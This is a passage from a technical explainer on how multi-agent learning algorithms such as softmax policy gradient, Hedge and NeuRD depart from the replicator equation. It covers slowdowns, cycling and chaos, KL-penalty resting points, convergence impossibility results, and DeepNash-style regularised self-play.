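xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)fᵢ − Σₖ≠ᵢ xᵢxₖfₖ = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

The difference fᵢ − φ is the action's advantage. Under natural policy gradient each score moves at its advantage, whereas under ordinary policy gradient it moves at its advantage times its own probability. Converting scores into probabilities gives

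dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) − Σₖ xₖ²(fₖ − φ)]

A rare action's probability now changes slowly for two reasons. The agent seldom tries the action, so the action's score seldom changes. When the score does change, the softmax formula makes the resulting change in probability proportional to the action's current probability, which is small. The replicator equation contains only the second factor. Hedge avoids the first because it receives the payoff of every action, including those the agent didn't take.

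*On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani et al., 2022) points out that softmax policy gradient still follows a replicator equation, but for a different game, in which the payoff of action i is xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) instead of fᵢ. Payoffs in that game are not linear in the players' probabilities, so most theorems about the replicator equation do not apply.

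### How much slower?

Suppose there are two actions and the better one always pays 1 more than the other. Write x for its probability. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x), and the time it takes to get from a starting probability x₀ to one half is

ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)

Under softmax policy gradient the better action's score rises at x(1 − x) and the other falls at the same rate, so dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)². Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive the same factor for agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Integrating 1/(2x²(1 − x)²) from x₀ to one half gives

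ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) + ½(1/x₀ − 1/(1 − x₀))

The first term is the replicator time and the second is the extra delay. For x₀ = 0.01 they are 4.6 and 49.5, for a total of 54.1. For x₀ = 0.001 they are 6.9 and 499.5, for a total of 506.4.

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach 50% under the replicator equation | Time under softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
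| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

Raising the learning rate does not remove the difference, because the size of the slowdown depends on the action's probability. Softmax policy gradient is half as fast as the replicator equation when that probability is one half, and about 50 times slower when it is 1 per cent.

Agents are just as slow to abandon an action they play almost all the time. Suppose an agent starts out cooperating 99.9 per cent of the time in a dilemma where defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. After 100 time units, the replicator equation predicts almost no cooperation, but a policy gradient agent still cooperates more than 99.8 per cent of the time. A researcher who stopped training there could easily mistake slow learning for stable cooperation.

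The softmax scores cause the delay, not gradient-following itself. The agents in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) adjust their action probabilities directly. In the example above, such an agent would go from 1 to 50 per cent in 0.49 time units. It would also reach 100 per cent in finite time, which never happens under the replicator equation.

### A switching opponent and a useless action

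Slow learning about rare actions matters most when the best action changes. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) tests this with matching pennies, in which the learner earns 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise. Its opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. After each round the learner sees the expected reward of every action, so luck does not affect its learning. The paper measures regret, which is what the best single action would have earned over all rounds minus what the learner earned. Here that action is tails, which earns 0.2 per round on average.

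Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant however long the match was, while policy gradient's grew roughly with the square root of the length. When the learner was given a third action, which always forfeits the round, Hedge's regret still stayed constant, but policy gradient's grew in proportion to the length of the match, so a longer match no longer reduced its average loss per round. The researchers tuned the step size separately for each length, so a badly chosen step size does not explain the result.

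The derivation above explains it. Suppose that just before the switch the learner plays heads 98 per cent of the time, tails 1 per cent and forfeit 1 per cent. After the switch the payoffs are −1 for heads, 1 for tails and −1 for forfeit, so the average is −0.98. Tails has an advantage of 1.98 but a probability of only 0.01, so its score rises by 0.0198 times the step size. Heads has a probability of 0.98, but its advantage is only −0.02 because the average is almost −1, so its score falls by 0.0196 times the step size. The gap between the two scores closes about 50 times more slowly than under Hedge. The score for forfeit hardly moves, whereas under Hedge it falls as fast as the score for heads. Hennes and colleagues attribute the additional regret to this difference.

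The second example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock beats scissors for 3 points and the other wins are worth 1. At the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses paper 60 per cent of the time and rock and scissors 20 per cent each. Under the replicator equation, the policies circle, but their average over time approaches this equilibrium because ln(xᵢ/xₖ) changes at the rate fᵢ − fₖ. If the policies stay away from the edges, this logarithm stays bounded, so the payoff differences must average to zero, and only the equilibrium gives every action the same payoff. Under softmax policy gradient, xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) − xₖ(fₖ − φ) averages to zero instead, which is a different condition. In the simulations, policy gradient's average moved towards the equilibrium but stopped short of it, and more training would not have closed the gap.

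### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues fix the problem by changing one line of the algorithm. Ordinary policy gradient adjusts each parameter of a network according to its effect on the action probabilities, weighted by the advantages. Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) uses the parameter's effect on the scores instead, which skips the softmax step where the extra factor arises. When each action has a separate score, that score changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage, and the algorithm is the same as Hedge. In a network, NeuRD is equivalent to using natural gradient for the final softmax step and ordinary gradient for everything before it. This avoids calculating the Fisher information matrix for the whole network, which would take a lot of computation. The scores can grow without limit, so in practice the algorithm stops pushing them beyond a threshold.

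The researchers compared the two algorithms on three small card games with hidden information: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a bidding game. Each policy was a network with two layers of 128 units, and they ran every experiment from 40 random starting points. They also reversed the sign of all rewards at intervals during training, so that a policy that had learned to win had to learn the opposite. They measured how much the players could gain by switching to their best responses, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. NeuRD improved faster and finished closer to equilibrium in all three games. It was also less sensitive to the strength of an added term that keeps policies from becoming too predictable.

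The algorithms differ in only one line, so the comparison is good evidence about the cause. It is weaker evidence about large systems, because the biggest game has only 2,124 distinguishable situations and reversing the rewards creates exactly the difficulty that NeuRD removes. The proof that average play approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games also assumes a separate score for every action in every situation, which a neural network does not have.

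Bouteiller and colleagues call the problem that NeuRD avoids a loss of plasticity. The term fits because an agent that is nearly certain of one action can hardly learn anything else.

### When slow learning changes the outcome

Against an opponent whose policy never changes, gradient training differs from the replicator equation only in speed. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with a separate score for each action always reaches the best response if there is only one, and that expected reward rises throughout. But with three or more actions, the agent can initially move away from the best response.

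Suppose three actions have payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the agent plays them with probabilities of 5, 75 and 20 per cent. The average payoff is 0.725. Under the replicator equation, the probability of the best action rises at a rate of 0.05 × 0.275 = 0.014. Under softmax policy gradient, it falls at a rate of about 0.003, because the second-best action is also above average and is played 15 times as often, so its score rises much faster. The agent first learns to play the second-best action almost all the time, then slowly learns to prefer the best one. Bernasconi and colleagues call such starting points bad initialisations. Starting with equal probabilities is never a bad initialisation. In games like rock-paper-scissors, however, for any other starting policy there is a fixed opponent strategy that makes it one.

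When both agents are learning, a delay in one agent's learning can change which equilibrium they reach. Suppose that in a stag hunt, a stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. One agent starts by hunting stag 80 per cent of the time and the other only 5 per cent. The second agent should learn to hunt stag because its partner usually does, and the first should learn to hunt hare because its partner seldom helps, so the outcome depends on which agent changes first. Under the replicator equation, the second agent learns quickly enough that both end up hunting stag. Under softmax policy gradient, the second agent hunts stag too rarely for that action's score to rise fast enough, so the first agent switches to hare and both end up hunting hare. With the first agent starting at 80 per cent, the second has to start above 3.4 per cent for both to end up hunting stag under the replicator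 equation, and above 7.7 per cent under policy gradient. The two equations have the same resting points and the same payoffs, but for policy-gradient agents that start at 80 and 5 per cent, the replicator equation would wrongly predict a payoff of 3 each instead of 1.

The replicator equation can also mispredict where training ends up when two actions are equally good. Under the equation, the ratio between their probabilities stays constant. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under softmax policy gradient, the ratio between two equally good best actions keeps growing in favour of the more probable one. Suppose an agent plays two equally good actions 20 and 10 per cent of the time and a bad one 70 per cent. When the bad action has fallen to 1 per cent, the good ones are at 66 and 33 per cent under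 the replicator equation, but at about 92 and 7 per cent under softmax policy gradient.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the less probable of the two good actions eventually disappears, but it must. The changes in the scores sum to zero, so as the bad action's score falls without limit, the sum of the other two must rise without limit. The difference between exp(−θ) for the two good actions stays constant, which caps the lower of their scores. Only the higher one can keep rising, so its action takes over. A group of such agents could therefore turn slight initial preferences between equally good actions into firm habits.

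Many of the replicator equation's other conclusions also hold for ordinary gradient training. Bernasconi and colleagues show that an evolutionarily stable mixture of all actions still attracts nearby policies in a single population, but not with two separate learners. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) studies a class of games with many situations, including all such games in which the agents share one reward. It proves that if the scores converge, the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium.

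### Shared parameters

In a game with many situations, Chen and colleagues derive the slope for an action's score as the frequency of the situation times the action's probability times its advantage. If an agent takes an action 1 per cent of the time in a situation that makes up 1 per cent of play, the slope is one ten-thousandth of the action's advantage. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2021 proof that softmax policy gradient can take exponentially long to converge even with a single agent.

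This formula still assumes that each situation has its own scores, so training in one situation changes behaviour in another only if it changes the payoffs there. A neural network calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so changing a parameter to improve behaviour in one situation also changes behaviour in others, whether or not that increases the payoff.

Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions.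 Training on B questions instead reversed the pattern.

A replicator equation for each label would have predicted no change on B questions, because training never included them. But training selected the character, and each character came with a complete set of behaviours. The equation might still describe this experiment reasonably well, apart from the softmax delay, if the modeller treated Alice and Bob as the strategies instead of individual answers. The modeller would need to know how the network organises its behaviour to identify those as the right strategies.

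The researchers deliberately created the link between the two labels, so the experiment shows that such an effect is possible but gives little indication of how common it is. The effect does not depend on artificial labels. When the researchers used two different sets of school-level questions instead, training on one set raised accuracy on that set from 17 to 34 per cent and lowered accuracy on the other from 36.5 per cent to zero. The effect also occurred in a model with 27 billion parameters.

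### Actions that training never samples

Under the replicator equation, an action's probability can grow from any positive value, however small. A real agent learns an action's reward only by trying it, and a language model has an enormous number of possible replies. In the main Alice and Bob experiment, training drew eight replies to each of 32 prompts at each of up to 500 steps, or 128,000 replies at most. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each time would have had an 88 per cent chance of never appearing. Its reward could then have no direct effect on training, although changes to shared parameters could still make the reply more or less likely. Barzdukas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues which suggests that reinforcement learning may mainly make a language model's existing ways of reasoning more frequent, rather than create new ones. One would expect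 this if training seldom samples promising but unlikely replies.

Gradient training can still reach the outcome the replicator equation predicts, but later, if the run is long enough for the agent to sample the best reply. In a shorter run, the agent may instead settle on the best of the replies it happened to try.

### Games played through a network

In a *hidden game*, each agent chooses the parameters of a network, the network turns them into a strategy, and a simple payoff table applies to the agents' strategies. An agent that could work backwards from a strategy to the parameters that produce it could ignore the network and solve the simple game. According to *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023), working backwards in this way is impossible in practice for realistic networks.

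The replicator equation eliminates dominated strategies, those that always earn less than some alternative. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that Hedge and related algorithms do the same in continuous time, as long as they update the scores directly. These algorithms also eliminate strategies that become dominated once others have been eliminated. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) extends the result to agents that observe payoffs with random errors.

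Dominated strategies can survive when training has to work through a network. Imagine a network with a single parameter θ, which defects in the prisoner's dilemma with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(θ³ − 3θ)))

Suppose the agent starts at θ = −2, where it defects 12 per cent of the time. Defecting has the higher payoff, so gradient training increases θ and the agent defects more often. At θ = −1 it defects 88 per cent of the time, but the slope of θ³ − 3θ is zero, so training stops. The agent still cooperates 12 per cent of the time, even though cooperation is dominated. It would defect almost all the time if θ were large, but to get there θ would first have to pass through values at which the agent defects less.

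*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) gives the general reason for a class of zero-sum hidden games. The network and its starting parameters determine the path along which the parameters can move, and the game affects only their speed and direction along it. Training cannot pass a point where the network's output stops responding to its parameters. Getting stuck at such a point is probably less likely than the one-parameter example suggests, since a network with billions of parameters usually has other directions in which it can improve. But because this can happen, the theorem about dominated strategies does not cover neural networks without further assumptions. The 2023 paper on hidden games restores convergence guarantees for some games by rescaling the gradient to compensate for the network's effect on it.

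### The penalty towards the starting policy

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting policy. If pᵢ is the starting probability of action i, the model maximises

Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ − λ Σᵢ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/pᵢ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the policy has not changed.

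The slope of this objective with respect to xᵢ is fᵢ − λ ln(xᵢ/pᵢ) − λ. Under natural gradient each score moves at this rate. The last term is the same for every action and has no effect, so the ratio of two probabilities obeys

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xₖ) = (fᵢ − fₖ) − λ [ln(xᵢ/xₖ) − ln(pᵢ/pₖ)]

The first term is the replicator equation, and the second pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. If the payoffs stay fixed, the two cancel when ln(xᵢ/xₖ) = ln(pᵢ/pₖ) + (fᵢ − fₖ)/λ. This holds for every pair of actions exactly when

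xᵢ is proportional to pᵢ exp(fᵢ/λ)

Training therefore ends with the starting probabilities, each reweighted by exp(payoff/penalty). The distance from this point, measured in log ratios, shrinks at rate λ. Ordinary softmax policy gradient with separate scores ends at the same point, because the objective has only one maximum, but it gets there at a different speed.

Suppose a model starts out defecting 1 per cent of the time and defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, it ends up defecting 2.7 per cent of the time, with λ = 0.2 about 60 per cent, and with λ = 0.1 about 99.6 per cent. The plain replicator equation predicts 100 per cent in every case. Because the penalty changes the final policy, a model that still cooperates after training may do so because of its starting policy rather than anything it learned about the game.

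If the starting policy gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to exp(payoff/λ), which is where a Q-learner with temperature λ settles. Garrido-Merchán lists this resting point as a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent plays better actions more often but keeps playing all of them. If the starting policy favours some actions, the pull is towards that policy instead of towards randomness.

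The larger the penalty is relative to the rewards, the more it restrains the model. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded correct answers with 1 and used a penalty of 0.04. According to the formula, the probability of a correct reply relative to an incorrect one could then rise by a factor of exp(25), or about 70 billion. A penalty this weak has little effect on any reply that training is likely to sample.

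When several agents learn at once, each agent's payoffs depend on the others' current policies. The formula is then a condition that every agent's policy must meet once the policies stop changing. It does not guarantee that they will stop changing, and when the penalty is weak, several sets of policies may satisfy it.

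## Do learning agents settle where the equations say they will?

Learning does not always end at a Nash equilibrium, though people often assume it does. At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, but whether agents that start elsewhere move towards it depends on the game and the learning rule. In many games, agents that follow the replicator equation exactly never settle.

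### Orbits in matching pennies

Take matching pennies with a stake of 1, where the first agent wins on a match. If the agents play heads with probabilities x and y, their replicator equations are

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)
dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The only equilibrium is for both agents to play heads half the time. Suppose instead that the first agent plays heads 80 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. The second agent does better with tails, so it plays heads less often. The first agent then also does better with tails, so it plays heads less often too. Once the first agent plays heads less than half the time, the second does better with heads again, and the two keep adjusting to each other.

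The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant because the logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1) and the logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the opposite rate. The product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so agents that start elsewhere can't reach the equilibrium. If the agents start with probabilities of heads of 80 and 50 per cent, the product is 0.04, and each agent's probability swings between 20 and 80 per cent for ever.

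Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, found a conserved quantity for every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. For the replicator equation it is

G = −Σ xᵢ* ln xᵢ

where x* is the equilibrium and the sum runs over both agents' actions. Each agent contributes to the rate of change of G its current payoff minus what its equilibrium policy would earn against the opponent's current policy. The two current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The two equilibrium payoffs also cancel, because each agent's equilibrium policy earns the same amount whatever the opponent does. G is therefore constant.

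With more than two actions, the policies may not trace a closed loop, but they are *recurrent*, meaning that from almost every starting point they return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. The proof represents each policy by the differences between its actions' scores. These differences change at rates that depend only on the opponent's policy, so a set of starting points can change shape but its volume stays the same. Since G also keeps the set within bounds, the set must keep returning to regions it has already passed through. The result extends to networks of agents that play zero-sum games with their neighbours, even if the agents use different algorithms from a family that includes Hedge.

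If some actions appear in no equilibrium, the agents gradually abandon them and circulate among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that the agents converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each agent plays one fixed action.

### Finite steps spiral outwards

The learners follow exact orbits only if their steps are infinitely small. Suppose two Hedge learners play matching pennies close to the equilibrium, with a step size of η. Each update moves them at right angles to the line joining them to the equilibrium, so they land slightly further out. Their distance from the equilibrium, measured in log odds, grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per update, which is greater than 1 for any step size. With η = 0.1, a full circuit takes 63 updates and ends about 37 per cent further out than it began. With η = 0.01, it ends about 3 per cent further out.

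Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, prove that this process is also chaotic. A small difference in accumulated payoffs between two runs grows exponentially. Its doubling time is at most proportional to 1/η², so steps ten times smaller can make doubling take about 100 times as long. Chaos also occurs when the agents use different algorithms or slowly reduce their step sizes. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), earlier proofs showed that the policies inevitably approach the boundary, where agents almost stop using some of their actions, even if the equilibrium uses all of them.

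Learning can look much better on average than it does step by step. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) prove that when two gradient learners with fixed steps play a zero-sum game with two actions each, their average regret goes to zero even as their policies move away from equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes, which would matter to anyone living under either party.

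### Random games with many actions

A little forgetting can stop agents from spiralling away from equilibrium. In the earlier rule for scores with forgetting, α is the fraction of each score that an agent forgets per round, and β is how strongly its choices respond to the scores. When agents using this rule play matching pennies close to equilibrium, their distance from it is multiplied by √((1 − α)² + β²) each round. With β = 0.1, they settle if they forget slightly more than 0.5 per cent per round. With β = 0.5, they need to forget more than 13 per cent, and with β above 1 they don't settle however much they forget.

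Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, applied this rule to two-player games with 50 actions per player. They drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned. They held β at 0.01 and varied α and the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs, where Γ = −1 means a zero-sum game and Γ = 0 means unrelated payoffs.

Learning usually converged when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When the payoffs were nearly unrelated and memories were long, the policies cycled or became chaotic. The most complicated chaos occurred when the correlation between the players' payoffs (Γ) was about −0.6 and the players forgot almost nothing. Galla and Farmer write that they do not know why. In one chaotic run, the probability of an action fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between periods of heavy use. The total payoff alternated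 between calm periods and periods of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

Zero-sum games were the most stable, even though they produce endless orbits under the replicator equation. This is probably because agents on an orbit are neither drawn toward the equilibrium nor pushed away from it, so even weak forgetting can make them settle. In other games, the payoffs can push agents away from an equilibrium, and forgetting has to overcome this push. The replicator equation is the case without forgetting (α = 0), where learning was least likely to settle.

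Researchers can study typical games by drawing payoffs at random, but the games people build for AI agents have more structure. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) classifies all games with two players and two actions by how play develops under a similar learning rule. Learning converged in games like the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Cycles and chaos occurred only when the best responses formed a loop, as in matching pennies, and the players adapted quickly.

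### More players

In Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, the same learning rule applies to any number of players p. If payoffs are unrelated and each player has a very large number of actions, learning reaches a unique stable point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. With β = 0.01, players must forget at least 1.6 per cent of their scores per round in a two-player game, 5 per cent in a ten-player game and 16 per cent in a hundred-player game. For payoffs between zero-sum and unrelated, the range of settings in which learning fails to settle also grows roughly with the square root of the number of players. With two players, a zero-sum game settles with any forgetting at all, but with three or more it needs some minimum amount. The share of settings where learning converges thus shrinks towards nothing as players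 are added.

When the players' payoffs are positively correlated, a long memory leads to many stable points instead of chaos. Learning then settles, but where it settles depends on where it started.

The evidence about games with many players comes almost entirely from the calculation. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, and then with only four actions each. The simulations matched the calculation well for two players with 50 actions and less well for five players with four, perhaps because the calculation assumes infinitely many actions.

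The random games also let each player's payoff depend on the exact combination of everyone else's actions, which is unrealistic for a large population. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, 2024) studies Q-learners that interact only with their neighbours in a network, and gives conditions on the game and the network that guarantee convergence regardless of the total number of agents. If a hundred trading programs each deal with three others, whether they converge may therefore depend more on the number of neighbours each has than on the total number of programs.

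Whether agents settle also depends on how they learn. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies random games that have a pure equilibrium, in which every player uses a single fixed action. If players switch to their best response but sometimes randomly keep their current action, the fraction of these games in which they fail to reach a pure equilibrium shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. This does not contradict the chaos result, because these players jump between fixed actions instead of adjusting probabilities gradually.

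### The impossibility theorem

Economists have often defended the Nash equilibrium by arguing that players will eventually reach it. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if it is deterministic and continuous and leaves agents where they are at every Nash equilibrium. Convergence here means that some function of the agents' policies falls steadily until they reach equilibrium and is constant across each connected set of equilibria.

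The proof uses a game with two players and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all possible policies has no holes. A rule that converged in the required sense would continuously squeeze this whole space into a thin tube around the loop. But the tube has a hole through the middle, which a continuous flow of this kind can't create.

There are four important limits to the theorem:

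- It does not show that learning fails in any particular game of interest. The game in the proof is *degenerate*, which means that its payoffs coincide in a way that almost no randomly chosen game's would.
- In every nondegenerate game, there is a rule that converges. It picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it. However, someone has to find that equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this for all games.
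- The theorem does not cover random rules. Agents that keep jumping to random policies will eventually come as close to an equilibrium as desired, though this can take exponentially long.
- A version for approximate equilibria does cover a set of games that is not negligibly small, but it assumes that agents stop at every approximate equilibrium.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that no rule whose steps are each quick to calculate can converge to equilibrium in every game, unless a class of problems that researchers believe to be hard turns out to be easy. They proved statements of this kind for two families of rules, but the general conjecture remains unproven. They also note that nobody has found a quickly computable rule that always converges in more than seventy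 years of trying.

An older result applies more directly to AI agents that train separately. Milionis and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that learning rules in which each player knows only its own payoffs cannot guarantee convergence, even in games with a single equilibrium. More computing power would not help such agents, because they don't know the other players' payoffs.

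### Potential games

Some games do guarantee convergence. In a *potential game*, a single function Φ of everyone's policies rises by exactly as much as any agent gains when that agent alone changes its policy. Games in which all agents share one reward are the simplest example, with the reward itself as Φ. Under the replicator equation,

dΦ/dt = Σ xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)²

where the sum runs over every agent's actions. The right-hand side is never negative, so Φ can only rise and the agents can't go round in circles. It stops rising only when every action that an agent still uses earns that agent the same amount.

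Route choice is also a potential game, and Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, use it to show how large steps break the guarantee. A large population of drivers chooses between two identical roads, and the cost of each road is proportional to its traffic. All drivers use multiplicative weights. If a share x takes the first road today, the share tomorrow is

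x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − ½)))

where a is roughly the step size times the total traffic. The equilibrium is an even split, and the drivers converge to it if a is below 8. With a = 10 and a starting share of 60 per cent, the share goes to 36, then 70, 24 and 81 per cent, and ends up alternating between about 86 and 14. Everyone abandons the crowded road at once and crowds the other.

The average share is still exactly one half, but the average driver's travel time is about 50 per cent longer than at equilibrium. When the two roads have different travel times, enough traffic makes the shares chaotic. For any fixed step size, however small, the system becomes unstable once traffic is heavy enough. A developer could therefore find a few copies of a routing agent stable in testing and still see them oscillate after deploying millions.

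### DeepNash

Theorists' knowledge of why the replicator equation orbits has also helped engineers to stop it from doing so. The best-known example is DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it through self-play with a method that repeats three steps:

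1. Choose a reference policy for each player. Apply the penalty from the previous section, with weight η, for moving away from this reference. Add the opponent's penalty to the player's own reward, so that the game stays zero-sum.
2. Run the replicator equation on the changed game until the policies stop moving.
3. Use the policies it reached as the new reference and start again.

The penalties work by making the distance from the resting point shrink. This distance, Σ xᵢ* ln(xᵢ*/xᵢ), differs from G only by a constant, and in the original game it never changes. In the game with penalties, where x* is the new resting point, it falls at the rate η Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)(ln xᵢ − ln xᵢ*), and no term in this sum is negative.

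The resting point of the changed game is usually not an equilibrium of the original, so the third step is necessary. In their matching pennies example, Perolat and colleagues start with a reference of 99.9 per cent heads for both players and η = 0.2. After the first round, the players are at about 90 and 26 per cent heads. Repeating the calculation gives 47 and 39 per cent after the second round and 48 and 50 per cent after the third.

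DeepNash, which plays Stratego, replaces the exact replicator equation with the NeuRD update and a deep neural network. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against top human players on the Gravon games site and ranked third there. The convergence proof does not cover the network, and nobody can calculate how far a Stratego policy is from equilibrium. The result is therefore strong evidence that the theory led to a good training method, but it does not establish that training reached the predicted equilibrium.

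Later work kept the regularisation but not the replicator equation. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human Stratego player with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Its training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both together. Sokota and colleagues say this helps damp "cyclical, divergent, or chaotic learning dynamics". Ataraxos also searches ahead during play, so regularisation is not the only reason for its strength.

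### Learning rules that don't orbit

Another option is to replace the replicator equation with one that converges in zero-sum games. In the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation,

dxᵢ/dt = [fᵢ − φ]₊ − xᵢ Σₖ [fₖ − φ]₊

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. An action with an above-average payoff gains probability even if the agent never plays it, so the growth of a good action does not have to wait until it is common.

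In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) built a learning algorithm on this equation and two related ones. A single reward is a noisy measure of an action's value. Suppose an action is exactly average, but its measured advantage is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The positive parts then average 0.5 instead of 0, so the agent would wrongly favour the action. To reduce this error, their algorithm stores the last K rewards and uses each action's average over them. They prove that it follows the chosen equation if K grows large while the step size shrinks fast enough to keep the policy almost constant over the stored period.

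They also show why letting the policies orbit and using their average can be a poor solution. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, one pairing is worth 6 and the others 1, and which pairing is worth 6 changes every 3,000 steps. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation adapted quickly after each change. The averages of the replicator equation and Hedge adapted slowly because they still included all the play from before the change. At step 12,000, policies from the first 3,000 steps still make up a quarter of the average.

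The new algorithm may not eliminate bad actions, because its family of equations includes the rule under which a "feeble twin" of paper could survive indefinitely. A developer may therefore have to choose between convergence and eliminating bad actions. Zhang and colleagues prove their results only for two-player games with a single situation, which are much simpler than training a large network.

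### Has anyone seen large networks cycle?

Large networks do become unstable when they train against each other. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Cheung and Piliouras call instability a major issue for these systems, and *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that gradient training is recurrent in a class of zero-sum games that depend on their parameters in a similarly complicated way. Perolat and colleagues report that self-play was hard to stabilise in StarCraft, Dota and Capture the Flag. Some developers trained each agent against its own past versions, which makes it harder for the agent to forget how to beat an old strategy.

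This evidence is mostly indirect, because noisy gradients, shared parameters and badly chosen step sizes can also make training unstable. To demonstrate cycling, a researcher would need to show that a network returns to earlier policies because each change is a good response to the opponent's last one. Cyclic rankings among finished agents, where each beats the next in a circle, make this possible, but training may not have followed that circle.

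Recent results suggest cycling is a smaller practical problem than the theory of plain zero-sum learning implies. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared algorithms in five large games over 7,000 training runs. Researchers had designed specialised methods because they believed simple self-play would fail, but these methods did no better than ordinary policy gradient methods.

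Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using policy gradient and playing it only against its current self. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The training included a bonus for unpredictable play and a limit on the size of each update, both of which should damp cycles. A moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. One would expect this if the policy were circling a better one, but Straka and colleagues point out that averaging also smooths out abrupt changes from single updates, which would help even if there were no cycle.

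### What a developer can use

The theory is most reliable for warning of problems. Before training starts, a developer can check whether best responses form a cycle, how many agents will react to the same signal at once, and how large their updates will be. The replicator equation and its discrete versions correctly predict the direction in which each of these factors changes the risk, and DeepNash shows that these equations can also suggest a remedy.

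Results about time averages apply less widely. They require fixed payoffs and a suitable learning rule, and softmax policy gradient can miss the equilibrium even on average. Developers also usually deploy a single version of an agent, not an average of its versions over training. In the matching pennies orbit above, a version saved when the first agent plays heads 80 per cent of the time loses 0.6 per round on average to an opponent that always plays tails, although the agent's average policy over the orbit can't be beaten.

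Predicting exactly where agents will settle requires the most information. Even in a potential game where agents learn in small steps, there may be several equilibria. Which one they reach depends on their starting policies and how quickly each learns, and a payoff table doesn't include either.

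## Does learning from one's own rewards lead to the same place as copying successful others?

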